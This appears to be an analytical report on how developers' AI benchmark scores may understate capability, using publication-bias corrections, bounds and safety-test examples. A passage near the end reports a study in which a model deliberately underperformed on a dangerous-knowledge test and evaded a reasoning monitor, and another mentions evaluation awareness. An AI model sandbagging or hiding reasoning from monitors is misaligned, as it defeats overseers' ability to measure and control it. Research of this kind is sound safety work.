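Committing to tests in advance stops an agency from running 30 benchmarks and publishing only the 9 worst results. It also lets critics dispute the choice of tests before they know the scores. The choice can still be biased, because an agency could commit to tests that it expects one country's models to fail.

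### Why a small gap can hide a large undershoot

None of these studies measures how far developers' scores fall below what the models can do. Suppose a model can reach a score of M with a stated amount of effort, while the developer published D and an outsider got O. The gap is then

O − D = (M − D) − (M − O).

The gap is how far the developer's score falls below what the model can reach, minus how far the outsider's score does. If a model can reach 80% but the developer published 60% and the outsider got 58%, the gap is −2 points, even though the developer's score is 20 points too low. The gap would also be −2 points if the developer had published 80% and the outsider had got 78%.

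The average difference of 5 points in SPAR's data therefore means that, apart from any errors in the scores, outside testers missed 5 points more of the models' ability than developers did. It doesn't show how much the developers missed, which could be nothing or 30 points. A comparison sets a minimum for how much a developer missed only when the outside score is higher by more than chance would explain. In Epoch's table, the outside score was higher for DeepSeek R1 and Mistral Large, but neither difference was significant.

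Outside testers were also unlikely to beat developers' scores by much in these sets because they weren't trying to. The sets consist mostly of launch scores and routine reruns. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis use standard set-ups so that they can compare models with each other, and CAISI fixed its harness and token limits for the same reason. None of them spent weeks building a harness for one model, as Palisade Research did for its hacking exercises. A match with a developer's score mainly shows that others can reproduce it with ordinary effort.

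GPQA Diamond is especially uninformative about undershoot, because its questions need no tools and a better harness would add little. Harnesses and computing budgets matter most on agentic benchmarks, where a model uses tools over many steps. Outsiders also check developers least on these benchmarks. In Reuel and colleagues' data, 15.1% of agentic results had a score only from the developer, a higher share than for any other type of benchmark.

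## How can the undershoot rate be estimated from a biased record?

Dividing the number of published outside results of each kind by the probability that such a result becomes public would correct the record for selective reporting. Nobody knows these probabilities for AI benchmarks, so it matters how much the estimate changes across plausible values. The corrected rate would apply to attempts to beat a score, and converting it into a rate for models takes further assumptions.

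### Dividing each count by its publication probability

In an invented example, outsiders make 200 attempts to beat developers' scores. Thirty end in an exceedance, 120 in a match and 50 in a shortfall. The *publication probability*, the chance that a result of a given kind becomes public, is 0.8 for exceedances, 0.1 for matches and 0.3 for shortfalls.

| Result | Attempts | Publication probability | Published results | Share of published results | Published results ÷ probability |
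|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceedance | 30 | 0.8 | 24 | 47% | 30 |
| Match | 120 | 0.1 | 12 | 24% | 120 |
| Shortfall | 50 | 0.3 | 15 | 29% | 50 |
| Total | 200 | – | 51 | 100% | 200 |

Exceedances make up 47% of the published results but only 15% of the attempts. In general, if a share rᵢ of attempts end in result i, and such results become public with probability pᵢ, their share of the published record is

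sᵢ = rᵢpᵢ / Σ rⱼpⱼ,

where Σ means the sum over all three kinds of result. To go the other way, an analyst divides each published count nᵢ by its publication probability:

rᵢ = (nᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ (nⱼ/pⱼ).

For exceedances this gives 30 / (30 + 120 + 50), or 15%.

*Assessing robustness to worst case publication bias using a simple subset meta-analysis* (Mathur, 2024) compares this correction to the way pollsters give more weight to underrepresented groups. If favorable studies are three times as likely to be published as others, each of the others should count three times as much. In the invented example, each published match represents ten attempts, and each published exceedance represents 1.25.

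The rate depends only on the ratios between the publication probabilities. If all three were half as large, the same published counts would imply 400 attempts instead of 200, but the exceedance rate would still be 15%. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) shows that the same is true of scientific studies, where multiplying every publication probability by a constant leaves the mix of published results unchanged. An analyst therefore doesn't need to know what share of exceedances become public, only that exceedances are, say, eight times as likely as matches to become public.

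The counts need cleaning before they can be used to calculate a rate. An exceedance that five news sites reported still counts as one, and a comparison between two different models doesn't belong in the count. All the results should also use the same margin and a similar level of effort.

### How much the assumed probabilities matter

Suppose an analyst has the 51 published results from the example and must guess the publication probabilities. The table shows what happens when the analyst varies only the guess for matches and gets the other two right.

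| Assumed publication probability for matches | Implied number of matches | Implied number of attempts | Estimated exceedance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 240 | 320 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 120 | 200 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 40 | 120 | 25% |

All three assumptions are plausible, and the highest estimate is more than two and a half times the lowest. The figure for shortfalls matters less here, since halving it to 0.15 gives an exceedance rate of 12% and doubling it to 0.6 gives 17%.

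Evidence from other fields doesn't narrow the range. In the social-science experiments that Franco and colleagues followed, strong results were three times as likely to be published as null results. If exceedances are also three times as likely to be published as matches and shortfalls, the exceedance rate is 24 / (24 + 3 × 27), or 23%. But Andrews and Kasy estimate that in experimental economics and psychology, statistically significant results are over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. With that ratio, the exceedance rate is below 3%.

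The ratio also varies by topic. In research on minimum wages, Andrews and Kasy found that studies showing a significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to appear as studies with no significant effect. In research on deworming children, insignificant results seemed more likely to appear than significant ones, though the data were also compatible with no selection. We have no good reason to think that AI benchmarking resembles any one of these fields.

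Chance adds more error because the estimate multiplies small counts by large weights. The number of published matches in the example would typically vary by three or four from its average of 12. With 8 published matches the estimate would be 19%, and with 16 it would be 12.5%. Chance variation in all three counts gives the estimate a standard error of about 4 percentage points, even if the assumed probabilities are exactly right.

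One set of publication probabilities also can't describe all outside testers, because routine testers probably publish far less selectively than companies that sell harnesses. Andrews and Kasy let the publication probability depend on known features of a study, such as the journal. For benchmarks, an analyst could do a separate calculation for each type of tester. Combining the results would require the actual probabilities, because the number of attempts each group made can't be calculated from ratios alone.

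Researchers can avoid some of these guesses by using a collection that accepts results whatever they show, such as SPAR's 194 pairs of developer and outside scores. But to keep out data-entry errors, SPAR sets aside any pair whose gap is more than three standard deviations from the benchmark's average. This rule could also remove the largest real exceedances.

The calculation fails completely for results that nobody publishes. Zero divided by any probability is still zero, so if no team reported a failed harness, the estimate would include none, however many there had been.

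### What a log of attempts would add

Medicine has a partial solution to this problem because clinical trial registries list planned trials whether or not their results were published. In *Adjusting for publication bias in meta-analysis via inverse probability weighting*, Huang, Morikawa and colleagues (2021) use these registries to estimate the probabilities of publication instead of assuming them. They choose probabilities that make the published trials, each weighted by the inverse of its probability, add up to the number of registered trials. They also match the trials' planned sizes, which helps show how the chance of publication changes with the strength of the result.

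A log of benchmark attempts would allow the same check. Suppose a log shows that outsiders made 200 attempts, and the analyst already knows the publication probabilities for exceedances and shortfalls. Dividing each published count by its probability gives a total of 80 attempts, which leaves 120 matches. Of those, 12 are public, so the publication probability for matches must be 0.1. The alternatives of 0.05 and 0.3 imply 320 and 120 total attempts, so neither would match the log's total.

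The analyst can use the total to solve for only one unknown, though. If none of the three probabilities is known, many combinations of them will give a total of 200. Huang and colleagues can estimate more because they assume a particular formula linking a trial's result to its chance of publication, and their estimates are reliable only if that formula is right.

### Bounds without publication probabilities

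Without making any such assumptions, an analyst who knows the number of attempts can still calculate the lowest and highest possible rates. In the invented example, 149 of the 200 attempts are unpublished. If none of them beat the developer's score, the exceedance rate is 24/200, or 12%. If all of them did, it is (24 + 149)/200, or 86.5%.

Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, gives the general formula. If q is the share of attempts with public results, and s is the share of those public results that are exceedances, the true rate lies between

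sq and sq + (1 − q).

Horowitz and Manski (1995) used bounds of this kind for surveys in which some people don't respond. The width of the range is 1 − q, the share of attempts that are unpublished. In the example it is 74.5 points, and it would be just as wide with 2,000 attempts if the same share were unpublished. Learning the results of half the unpublished attempts would cut it to about 37 points.

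The range also narrows if we assume that exceedances are at least as likely as other results to become public. Their true rate then can't be higher than their share of the published record, which reduces the upper bound from 86.5% to 47%. This assumption is easy to accept for results from people who build harnesses, but less safe for results from a company's critics, who may be keener to publish a shortfall.

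Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions that deserve less trust, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". The estimate of 15% is much more precise than a range of 12% to 47%, but it depends on the analyst choosing the right ratios between three unknown probabilities.

For real benchmarks, nobody knows even how many attempts were made. Without that number, the lower bound falls toward zero, because 24 known exceedances would be 12% of 200 attempts but only 2.4% of 1,000. The upper bound of 47% would still hold, because it doesn't depend on the number of attempts.

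### From attempts to models

The 15% in the example is the share of attempts that succeed. It can differ greatly from the undershoot rate, which is the share of developer scores that are too low, because several teams may try to beat the same score.

A single outside result above the developer's score proves that the score was too low, provided that the result comes from the same model and test, the difference is too large to be chance, and it doesn't come from fitting the harness to the particular questions. If one team gets such a result and nine others don't, the model can still reach the higher score.

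A null result proves much less, because it shows only that one method failed. Its weight depends on how often the method would detect a score that really was too low. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a score is too low, and the method would reveal this in three cases out of ten. One null result lowers that chance only to 41%, and five independent null results lower it to 14%.

Repeated attempts make a large difference to the share of models whose scores outsiders beat. If each attempt has a 15% chance of success, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

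1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%.

If outsiders spread the 200 attempts evenly over 20 models, each with one developer score, they would beat that score at least once for about 16 of the models, even though 170 of the 200 attempts would fail to beat it.

In practice, attempts aren't independent, because some scores have plenty of room to rise and others have almost none. If attempts succeed 75% of the time on a fifth of the models and never on the rest, the success rate per attempt is still 15%. But after ten attempts on each model, outsiders would have beaten the developer's score for only about 20% of the models, compared with about 80% if attempts were independent.

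Teams also copy each other's harnesses. If a method can't improve a model's score, a second team using much the same method will probably fail too, so ten similar attempts may provide little more evidence than one.

Popular models also get more attempts. If half the models get 19 attempts each and the other half get one, the average is still ten. Even if every attempt independently had a 15% chance of beating the developer's score, outsiders would then beat it for about 55% of the models.

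False exceedances push the figure up instead. Under the usual 95% test, a change that has no effect will look like an exceedance about 2.5% of the time. If testers tried ten such changes on each model, 22% of the models would have at least one apparent exceedance, even if no developer's score was too low.

To estimate a rate for models, an analyst therefore needs to know how many attempts each model received and how similar they were. Selective publication may matter less at this level. If a model has had ten null results, each with a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance that at least one will appear in the record is 65%. But a model with a single null result has only a 10% chance of appearing, so most little-tested models would still be missing.

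### Why a shortfall does not cancel an exceedance

Subtracting the shortfalls from the exceedances can hide scores that were too low, because a shortfall on one model can't change what another model achieved. In the invented example, 50 shortfalls and 30 exceedances might suggest that developers' scores are too high on the whole, but the 30 successful attempts still beat scores that were too low.

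The same is true of several results for a single model. Two outside scores for gpt-oss-120b on SWE-bench Verified were far below OpenAI's, and a third, obtained with a better harness, was higher. The three outside scores average far below OpenAI's, but the highest valid score is the best evidence of what the model can do.

Shortfalls affect the estimate in two ways. Each one counts as a failed attempt to beat the developer's score, which lowers the success rate per attempt. A shortfall can also expose a mistake in the developer's score, and correcting it changes the number outsiders have to beat. When IQuest Lab corrected its SWE-bench score from 81.4% to 76.2%, an outside score of, say, 80% would have gone from falling short of the developer's score to beating it.

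### Statistical corrections from other fields

Researchers in medicine and psychology have developed several methods to detect or correct for unpublished studies. Most of these methods concern the average effect across a set of studies, such as how much a drug reduces the risk of death, whereas the undershoot rate is a frequency. They also tend to need many studies or studies that closely resemble each other.

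**Rosenthal's file-drawer count.** Rosenthal (1979), in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, describes an extreme case in which journals contain the 5% of studies that found an effect by luck, while the other 95% sit in file drawers. Rosenthal's remedy is to calculate how many hidden null studies it would take to make the published finding insignificant. If K published studies have an average z-score of Z (the effect divided by its standard error), the number is

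K²Z²/2.706 − K.

Scargle (1999), in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*, showed that Rosenthal's formula can overestimate how many hidden studies it would take to overturn a finding, so a large number can be falsely reassuring. The formula treats the hidden studies as if they averaged zero. If the luckiest studies became public, the hidden ones must average less than zero, and fewer of them are enough to overturn the finding. In Scargle's example, 1,000 studies test an effect that doesn't exist, and only the luckiest 50 are published. By Rosenthal's formula, it would take about 3,900 hidden studies to overturn the result, but the 950 that exist are enough.

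The count is also of little use for benchmarks because it tests whether there is any effect at all, and some harness gains are plainly real. A more useful number is how many hidden failures would bring the exceedance rate below a chosen level. In the invented example, the rate falls below 10% if more than 189 attempts went unpublished and all of them failed.

**Selection models** estimate the publication probabilities from the published results themselves. McShane, Böckenholt and Hansen (2016), in *Adjusting for Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*, trace these models to a 1984 paper by Larry Hedges, who assumed that all studies measure the same effect and that only significant results are published. Hedges (1992), in *Modeling Publication Selection Effects in Meta-Analysis*, lets the true effects differ between studies and the chance of publication change in steps with a study's level of significance.

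The usual version assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve, then finds the curve and the publication probabilities that together best fit the published results. If the curve implies equal numbers of significant and insignificant results, but 40 significant and only 20 insignificant ones have been published, the model estimates that half of the insignificant results are missing.

The inference depends heavily on the shape of the curve. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (Schimmack, 2026) simulated sets of studies and removed half of the insignificant results. When the simulation fitted the model's assumptions, the model estimated that 54% of the insignificant results remained, close to the true 50%. When the true effects were skewed and weaker studies were more likely to disappear, it estimated 120%, which would mean that insignificant results were more likely to appear than significant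 ones.

Larger sets of simulations showed similar problems. With 100 studies, the model detected selective publication 77% of the time when there were no false positives and selection followed a single step. When selection was gradual and a fifth of the significant results were false positives, the model detected it only 12% of the time. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true amount of bias only about half the time.

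Schimmack prefers a method called z-curve, which estimates the missing results from the spread of the significant ones. Schimmack helped develop z-curve and so has a stake in the comparison. The method's intervals are more trustworthy in the simulations but often very wide. In one case with more than 2,000 significant results, the interval for the excess of significant results ran from −5 to +20 percentage points.

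Selection models are a poor fit for benchmark gains. Many attempts probably gain almost nothing while a few gain 50 points or more, a distribution far from a bell curve. The models also require a standard error for each result, which evaluators seldom publish.

For small sets of studies, Vevea and Woods (2005), in *Publication Bias in Research Synthesis*, suggest assuming several patterns of selection in advance and seeing how the estimate changes under each. McShane and colleagues recommend using selection models mostly in this way, rather than to produce a single corrected number. A simple version is to divide the published counts by several sets of assumed publication probabilities.

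Andrews and Kasy compare published studies with later replications. If publication were not selective, the original and the replication would be interchangeable, so cases where only the original is significant would be as common as cases where only the replication is. If the first kind is ten times as common, significant originals must have been ten times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

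This method works only if replications become public whatever they show. Andrews and Kasy note that it can fail if replications appear only when they "debunk" earlier results. To use it for benchmarks, someone would have to rerun a representative set of published outside tests, including those that matched developers' scores, and report every result.

Even then, the method would reveal little about the largest gains, because it relies on results that change category on a rerun, and a 50-point gain will almost never become a match by chance. The reruns would mainly show how selective publication is for gains close to the limit of measurement error.

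Andrews and Kasy also have a method that needs no replications. It compares precise studies with imprecise ones and assumes that the true effect is unrelated to precision. This assumption is doubtful for benchmarks, because small and large tests often measure different skills. For example, there is no reason to expect a new harness to raise scores equally on AIME 2025 and the much larger SWE-bench Verified.

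Duval and Tweedie introduced **trim and fill** in 2000. The method starts from a funnel plot, which charts each study's effect against its precision. Small studies' results vary more than large ones', so a complete set should form a symmetrical funnel. If one side looks thin, the method adds mirror images of studies from the other side and recalculates the average.

The documentation for metafor, a statistical software package, warns that this only shows how sensitive the average is to one kind of selection and doesn't produce a more valid estimate. According to Mathur, funnel-plot methods in effect assume that publication bias favors large effects rather than statistically significant ones and never affects the largest studies.

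Funnel plots are especially misleading for percentages. *Efficacy and safety of nab-paclitaxel*, a review of a lung cancer drug, explains that the standard error of a percentage shrinks as it approaches 0 or 100, which can make the funnel lopsided even if no studies are missing. On GPQA Diamond, the standard error is 3.6 points for a model that scores 50% but only 1 point for one that scores 98%. The stronger model also can't gain more than 2 points. Small gains will therefore look precise and large ones imprecise, a pattern that analysts usually interpret as a sign of missing studies.

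### What works with a few dozen dissimilar cases

The public record of outside attempts to beat developers' scores contains at most a few dozen cases, spread over different models, benchmarks and harnesses. The table compares how the methods would perform with so few and such varied cases.

| Method | What it requires | Use with a few dozen dissimilar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal's count | Hidden results that average zero | Easy to calculate, but doesn't estimate a rate |
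| Selection models | The right shape for true effects and for selection, and often hundreds of studies | Unreliable as an estimate |
| Andrews and Kasy's replications | Reruns that become public whatever they show | Impossible until someone does the reruns |
| Trim and fill | A funnel that would be symmetrical without selection | Misleading for percentages |
| Assumed publication probabilities | A plausible range for the ratios between them | Usable, if the result is a range |
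| Manski's bounds | The number of attempts | Usable but wide |

Only the last two approaches, bounds and assumed publication probabilities, are suitable for estimating the rate now. This agrees with Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), who say in *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* that most methods for estimating selection from the data need large samples, while sensitivity analysis can handle small ones. The two approaches also work well together, because the bounds show what the data establish without further assumptions, and the assumed probabilities show which beliefs about publication would justify a narrower range.

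Neither approach makes the cases more comparable. An exceedance rate that combines multiple-choice tests with hacking exercises is an average over whatever mix of tests outsiders happened to choose. Splitting the 24 published exceedances into four types of benchmark would make the cases within each group more comparable, but it would leave only about six per group, so chance errors would be much larger.

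### The size of published gains

Selective publication also exaggerates the size of gains, which requires a separate correction. An average gain of 3 points across all attempts could mean every attempt gained 3 points, or 15% of attempts gained 20 points and the rest gained nothing. Most of the methods from other fields estimate only the average, so they can't distinguish these two cases.

The exaggeration is worst for gains close in size to the measurement error. Suppose a new harness truly adds 5 points, the standard error of the measured gain is 3 points, and teams publish only statistically significant gains, which here means gains above 5.9 points. About 38% of teams would get a result large enough to publish, and the average published gain would be 8 points, which overstates the true gain by 60%.

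A true gain of 50 points would pass the same threshold every time, so the published average would be about right. Selective reporting therefore makes both large and small gains look more common than they are, but it exaggerates the size of only the small ones.

The simplest way to correct the size of a selectively reported gain is to repeat the test and use only the second result. Komiyama and Maehara propose a similar approach for machine learning papers. An inspector tests the new method on datasets chosen without regard to the results, then checks whether its average gain is significantly smaller than the reported one. This also detects when researchers chose datasets that suited their method, which a rerun on the same data would miss.

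If nobody can rerun the tests, there is a way to limit how far selective publication could distort the average gap. Hu and colleagues describe a formula by Copas and Jackson for the largest possible bias when a given number of studies are unpublished. If all the results have the same standard deviation σ, the average can be too high by at most

σ × φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/p,

where p is the share of results that are public, φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p of the curve below it. For 51 public results out of 200, the limit is about 1.26σ. With a standard deviation of 11 points, roughly that of the gaps in SPAR's data, the published average could be about 14 points too high. A published average of +10 would then be compatible with a true average of −4.

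The formula assumes that results follow a bell curve and that more precise studies are at least as likely to appear as less precise ones. Hu and colleagues show that some common models of selective publication break the second assumption, and offer a more general bound that a computer has to calculate. The bell curve assumption remains a problem for benchmark gains, since a few very large gains would not fit it.

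Mathur recommends another worst-case check: discard every significant favorable study and average the rest. *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* applied it to 13 sets of studies, and the average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17 standard deviations, so some effect remained even under extreme assumptions about publication. The check is uninformative for outside benchmark scores, because discarding those that beat the developers' scores leaves only matches and shortfalls, whose average gap must be near zero or negative.

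Saidi and colleagues tried to correct the published accuracy of machine learning systems that diagnose brain disorders. They assumed that accuracy rises smoothly with the number of patients, that noise shrinks at a known rate, and that teams publish only results above some threshold. They then estimated the accuracy these systems would reach with unlimited data and compared it with later studies of at least 1,000 participants.

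| Condition | Corrected estimate (95% interval) | Later large study |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% |

The later result falls inside the interval for two of the three conditions. For autism, the corrected estimate was still 12 points higher than the large study found. Fitting one curve to many studies was reasonable because these systems all performed the same kind of task. Outside attempts on different AI benchmarks share no such curve, so rerunning the largest gains is a better way to measure how big they are.

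## How should a new model's pre-release score be adjusted?

Methods that correct for selective publication estimate how often scores in a group are off. To adjust one new score, an analyst must first decide which past scores it resembles, and that choice can matter more than the correction. Suppose 10% of launch scores and 40% of safety-test scores are too low by some stated margin. Pooling equal numbers of each gives a rate of 25%, which is wrong for both, and pooling nine launch scores for every safety-test score gives 13%.

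### Do developers try less hard on safety tests?

The main argument for separating launch scores from safety-test scores is that companies have different incentives for each. A high launch score attracts customers, so a company will look hard for settings that raise it. A high score on a test of hacking or weapons-related biology can bring delays and costly safeguards, so the company has less reason to look for such settings. If that is right, we should expect safety-test scores to be too low more often than launch scores.

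The effect of incentives could be large or close to zero, because nobody seems to have compared launch scores with scores on hacking and AI research tests using similar tasks and similar outside effort. The best-known outside gains came on hacking and AI research tests, while outsiders who reran the tests behind launch scores got slightly lower results on average. Incentives could explain this difference, but the harness also matters more on hacking tests, and the people behind the gains had set out to raise scores, whereas most of the launch-score comparisons were routine reruns.

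Developers also have reason to find dangerous abilities early, since they may be held responsible for the damage if they miss one. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking, it went well beyond ordinary benchmark settings by having the model attack a widely used browser with up to 64 helper agents and no expert guidance. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the browser's protections, and it adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", a level above "High" in its risk framework.

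A dangerous ability can also be a selling point, as Astra's hacking scores were in OpenAI's launch post.

Outside evaluators sometimes get to check safety-test scores before release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gave a pre-release version of Astra its Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with viruses. Of the questions Astra answered, it got 57.8% right. OpenAI reported 55.78% on what appears to be the same test, but counted refusals as wrong. Leaving refusals out raises OpenAI's figure to about 60%, roughly 2 points above SecureBio's. On a 322-question test, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's score was therefore not low compared with SecureBio's, although a better harness can't add much on this kind of test.

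The incentive argument is plausible but unproven. Keeping the two groups apart still makes sense because they contain different kinds of tests, and a score that is too low does more harm when a company uses it to decide on safeguards.

### Testing with the safeguards off

A model that refuses a question gets no credit for knowing the answer, so developers often test a "helpful-only" version, which they have trained to answer requests that the public version would refuse. Even so, the helpful-only version often scores no higher than the public one.

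SecureBio ran the ordinary version of GPT-5 and a helpful-only version, trained not to refuse requests, ten times each on five biology tests. According to OpenAI, the helpful-only version scored 42.9% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, compared with 53.7% for the ordinary one. It scored about 4 and 5 points lower on two other tests and roughly the same on the remaining two. The ordinary version rarely refused these questions, so removing refusals could raise scores only a little, and the extra training may have made the model somewhat less capable.

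Anthropic describes a similar problem in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. Experts who tested whether the model could help with biological weapons mostly used an earlier, helpful-only version. That version still refused or underperformed occasionally, and Anthropic suspects it was somewhat weaker than the final model in the ways that mattered most. The company says this modestly lowers its confidence in the results.

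The safest practice is to test both the ordinary and helpful-only versions of a model and use the higher score, as OpenAI did when it tested Astra on predicting how mutations change a human protein. The ordinary version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35. On a test about how coronaviruses enter cells, the helpful-only version scored higher, at 0.45 to the ordinary version's 0.42.

Safeguards can lower launch scores too. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, yet Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench. Its cybersecurity safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. The right starting score depends on who will use the model. Ordinary customers get Fable, but according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*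 (2026), organizations doing security or biomedical research can apply for the latest Mythos. Someone who stole the model would also avoid the outer safeguards.

### What should move the estimate

**The type of task** matters most. A multiple-choice score from a major developer needs little adjustment. If a company reports 90% on GPQA Diamond, the best guess for an outside rerun is 89% or 90%. Small changes to the test can move such scores a few points in either direction. When Anthropic updated its software for the virology test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. But on long agent tasks, changing the harness can easily add 10 points or more.

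**The harness and the computing budget** show how much a developer has already tried. Anthropic discloses that, on an RNA sequence design task, it gave each model two hours of tool use, a million tokens and eight attempts. It also ran a version with 24 hours, two million tokens and reports on eight earlier attempts by another model, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. The basic score was therefore not the model's limit, but the result doesn't show whether the larger budget or the added information helped, because Anthropic changed both at once.

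A graph of score against token budget is more useful than a single score. If the score is still rising when the tokens run out, a larger budget would probably raise it further. OpenAI publishes such a graph for ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. When a developer doesn't disclose its budget, the analyst should widen the range of plausible scores, because the budget may have been very small or very large.

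More reasoning doesn't always help, though. Anthropic says in a correction to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Fable did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at high effort rather than maximum effort.

**The number of attempts** matters most when the score is near zero. OpenAI reported that its ChatGPT agent had failed all 16 attempts to break into a simple simulated network. When the company later ran 30 attempts, the agent succeeded once. If its true success rate is 1 in 30, the chance of 16 straight failures is (29/30)^16, or 58%, so zero successes was the most likely result in the first test. Sixteen straight failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 17%, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. More attempts will raise a score less if it already counts the best of a dozen.

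**The gap between a score and 100%** limits how far the score can be adjusted upward, but on a safety test, the distance to the threshold matters more. On a test of correcting laboratory instructions, Astra scored 45.37% after OpenAI counted refusals as correct, and the threshold was 54%. Ten more correct answers out of 108 would have put Astra over the threshold.

**Time since release** determines how much outside evidence exists. When OpenAI released Astra, nobody had independently reproduced any of the scores in its announcement, according to TNW (2026). So if no outside test has beaten a developer's score in the first week, we learn almost nothing about whether that score was too low. A year of serious attempts on a popular benchmark without a higher result would be fairly good evidence that the score was not far too low.

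The age of the comparable cases also matters. Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models struggled with the game Pokémon FireRed even when a harness gave them extra tools, whereas Fable 5 finished it with a minimal harness that showed it only the screen. Large harness gains from 2024 may therefore overstate what a harness would add to a new model. But harness changes can still produce large gains. Keeping Astra's reasoning between moves raised its ARC-AGI-3 score by 36 points at maximum effort.

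### Gains that needed later tools

Some of the gains that outsiders find after a release were possible on the first day, because anyone could have given the model more tokens, more attempts or an ordinary command line. Other gains depend on something that didn't exist yet. For example, Palisade Research's highest score on its hacking exercises needed o1-preview, which OpenAI released four months after GPT-4o. Only Palisade's slightly lower score with GPT-4o alone can show that a score published at GPT-4o's release was too low at the time.

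It is often hard to tell which kind of gain a later score reflects. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved 19 of 197 tasks in FrontierCyber, a test of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real products. Irregular had switched off the safeguards and used the best result from several harnesses. In the Astra system card, OpenAI gives Irregular's result for the same model as 34 of 226. If the larger set includes all the original tasks and Sol's results on them didn't change, Sol solved 15 of the 29 added tasks, more than half, compared with about a tenth of the originals. Either the new tasks were much easier or Sol did better on the old ones in a later test, but we can't tell which from the two totals.

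Someone judging how well a company tested its model should leave out later gains, but someone choosing safeguards should include them, because the safeguards have to work for as long as people can use the model. This is especially important for models with downloadable weights, since the developer can't withdraw copies that people already have.

### What "lower bound" means in a system card

Developers often warn that their safety-test scores may be too low. In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI wrote that "evaluations represent a lower bound for potential capabilities", because better prompts, further training, longer runs or a different harness could reveal more capabilities. OpenAI repeated the sentence in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and, with one word changed, in the Astra card of September 2026.

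The warning is right about the direction of the error, because a success shows that the model can do the task, whereas a failure may be caused by the harness. But it gives no estimate of the error's size, and would be equally true if better testing added 1 point or 50. OpenAI also used nearly the same words for GPT-5, which it judged to be below the High threshold for hacking, and for Astra, which it judged to be above the Critical one. The wording therefore doesn't help a reader decide how far to adjust a particular score.

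Even the usual direction of the adjustment has exceptions. OpenAI thinks Astra's 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench may be too high, because the model had probably learned about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that one.

OpenAI does quantify one source of error, refusals. For four biology tests, it reports both the raw score and a "conservative upper bound" that counts every refusal as a correct answer. The fourth column below gives an estimate between the two, based on the assumption that the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on the ones it answered.

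| Astra's biology test | Raw score | Refusals counted as correct | Refusals left out | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 60% | 31% |
| Correcting published lab instructions | 41.4% | 45.4% | 43% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 86% | 80% |
| Correcting unpublished lab instructions | 48.4% | 63.5% | 57% | 36.4% |

The adjustment changes the result for only one of the four tests, the hands-on test. Astra answered about 44 of the 60 questions on that test and got 38 of them right. Astra's raw score is well below the threshold, but either correction puts it above. The upper bound accounts only for refusals, so a better prompt or harness could still raise the score on any of the four tests.

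Anthropic says much the same. It calls getting the most scientific help out of a model "challenging and error-prone", even for experienced researchers. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might be better at acting covertly than the company believes. Anthropic gives no number for either.

A model could also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried this unprompted. The experiment shows that Astra can hide its ability when told to, but gives no evidence that it did so in its real safety tests. If a model did underperform on purpose in a real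 test, a larger budget or a better harness might not raise its score.

Scores are also harder to adjust when a model recognizes that it is being tested, because this may change its behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic estimates neither the direction nor the size of this effect in Claude Mythos 5.2's alignment tests. Without that estimate, a reader doesn't know which way to adjust the results of such tests.

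### From a range to a decision

Suppose a model scores 62% on a hacking test, and its developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that reaches 75%. The developer used a plain harness, a budget of one million tokens and one attempt per task. The question is how likely the model is to gain at least 13 points with the effort a real attacker might make.

The analyst finds 50 earlier safety-test scores that outsiders seriously tried to beat, all with similar tasks, budgets and room to rise. In 6 cases, the outsiders gained at least 13 points with tools available to attackers. In 25, they are known to have gained less. The other 19 results never became public. Counting those 19 first as failures and then as successes gives a range from 6/50, or 12%, to 25/50, or 50%. The chance that the new model would cross the threshold lies in that range if the 50 cases are a fair guide to it.

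That range looks too wide to be useful, but the decision may not need anything narrower. Let p be the chance that the model would cross the threshold, and let wrongly omitting the safeguard cost k times as much as adding it needlessly. Adding it then has an expected cost of 1 − p, and omitting it has an expected cost of kp. Adding it is cheaper when

p > 1/(1 + k).

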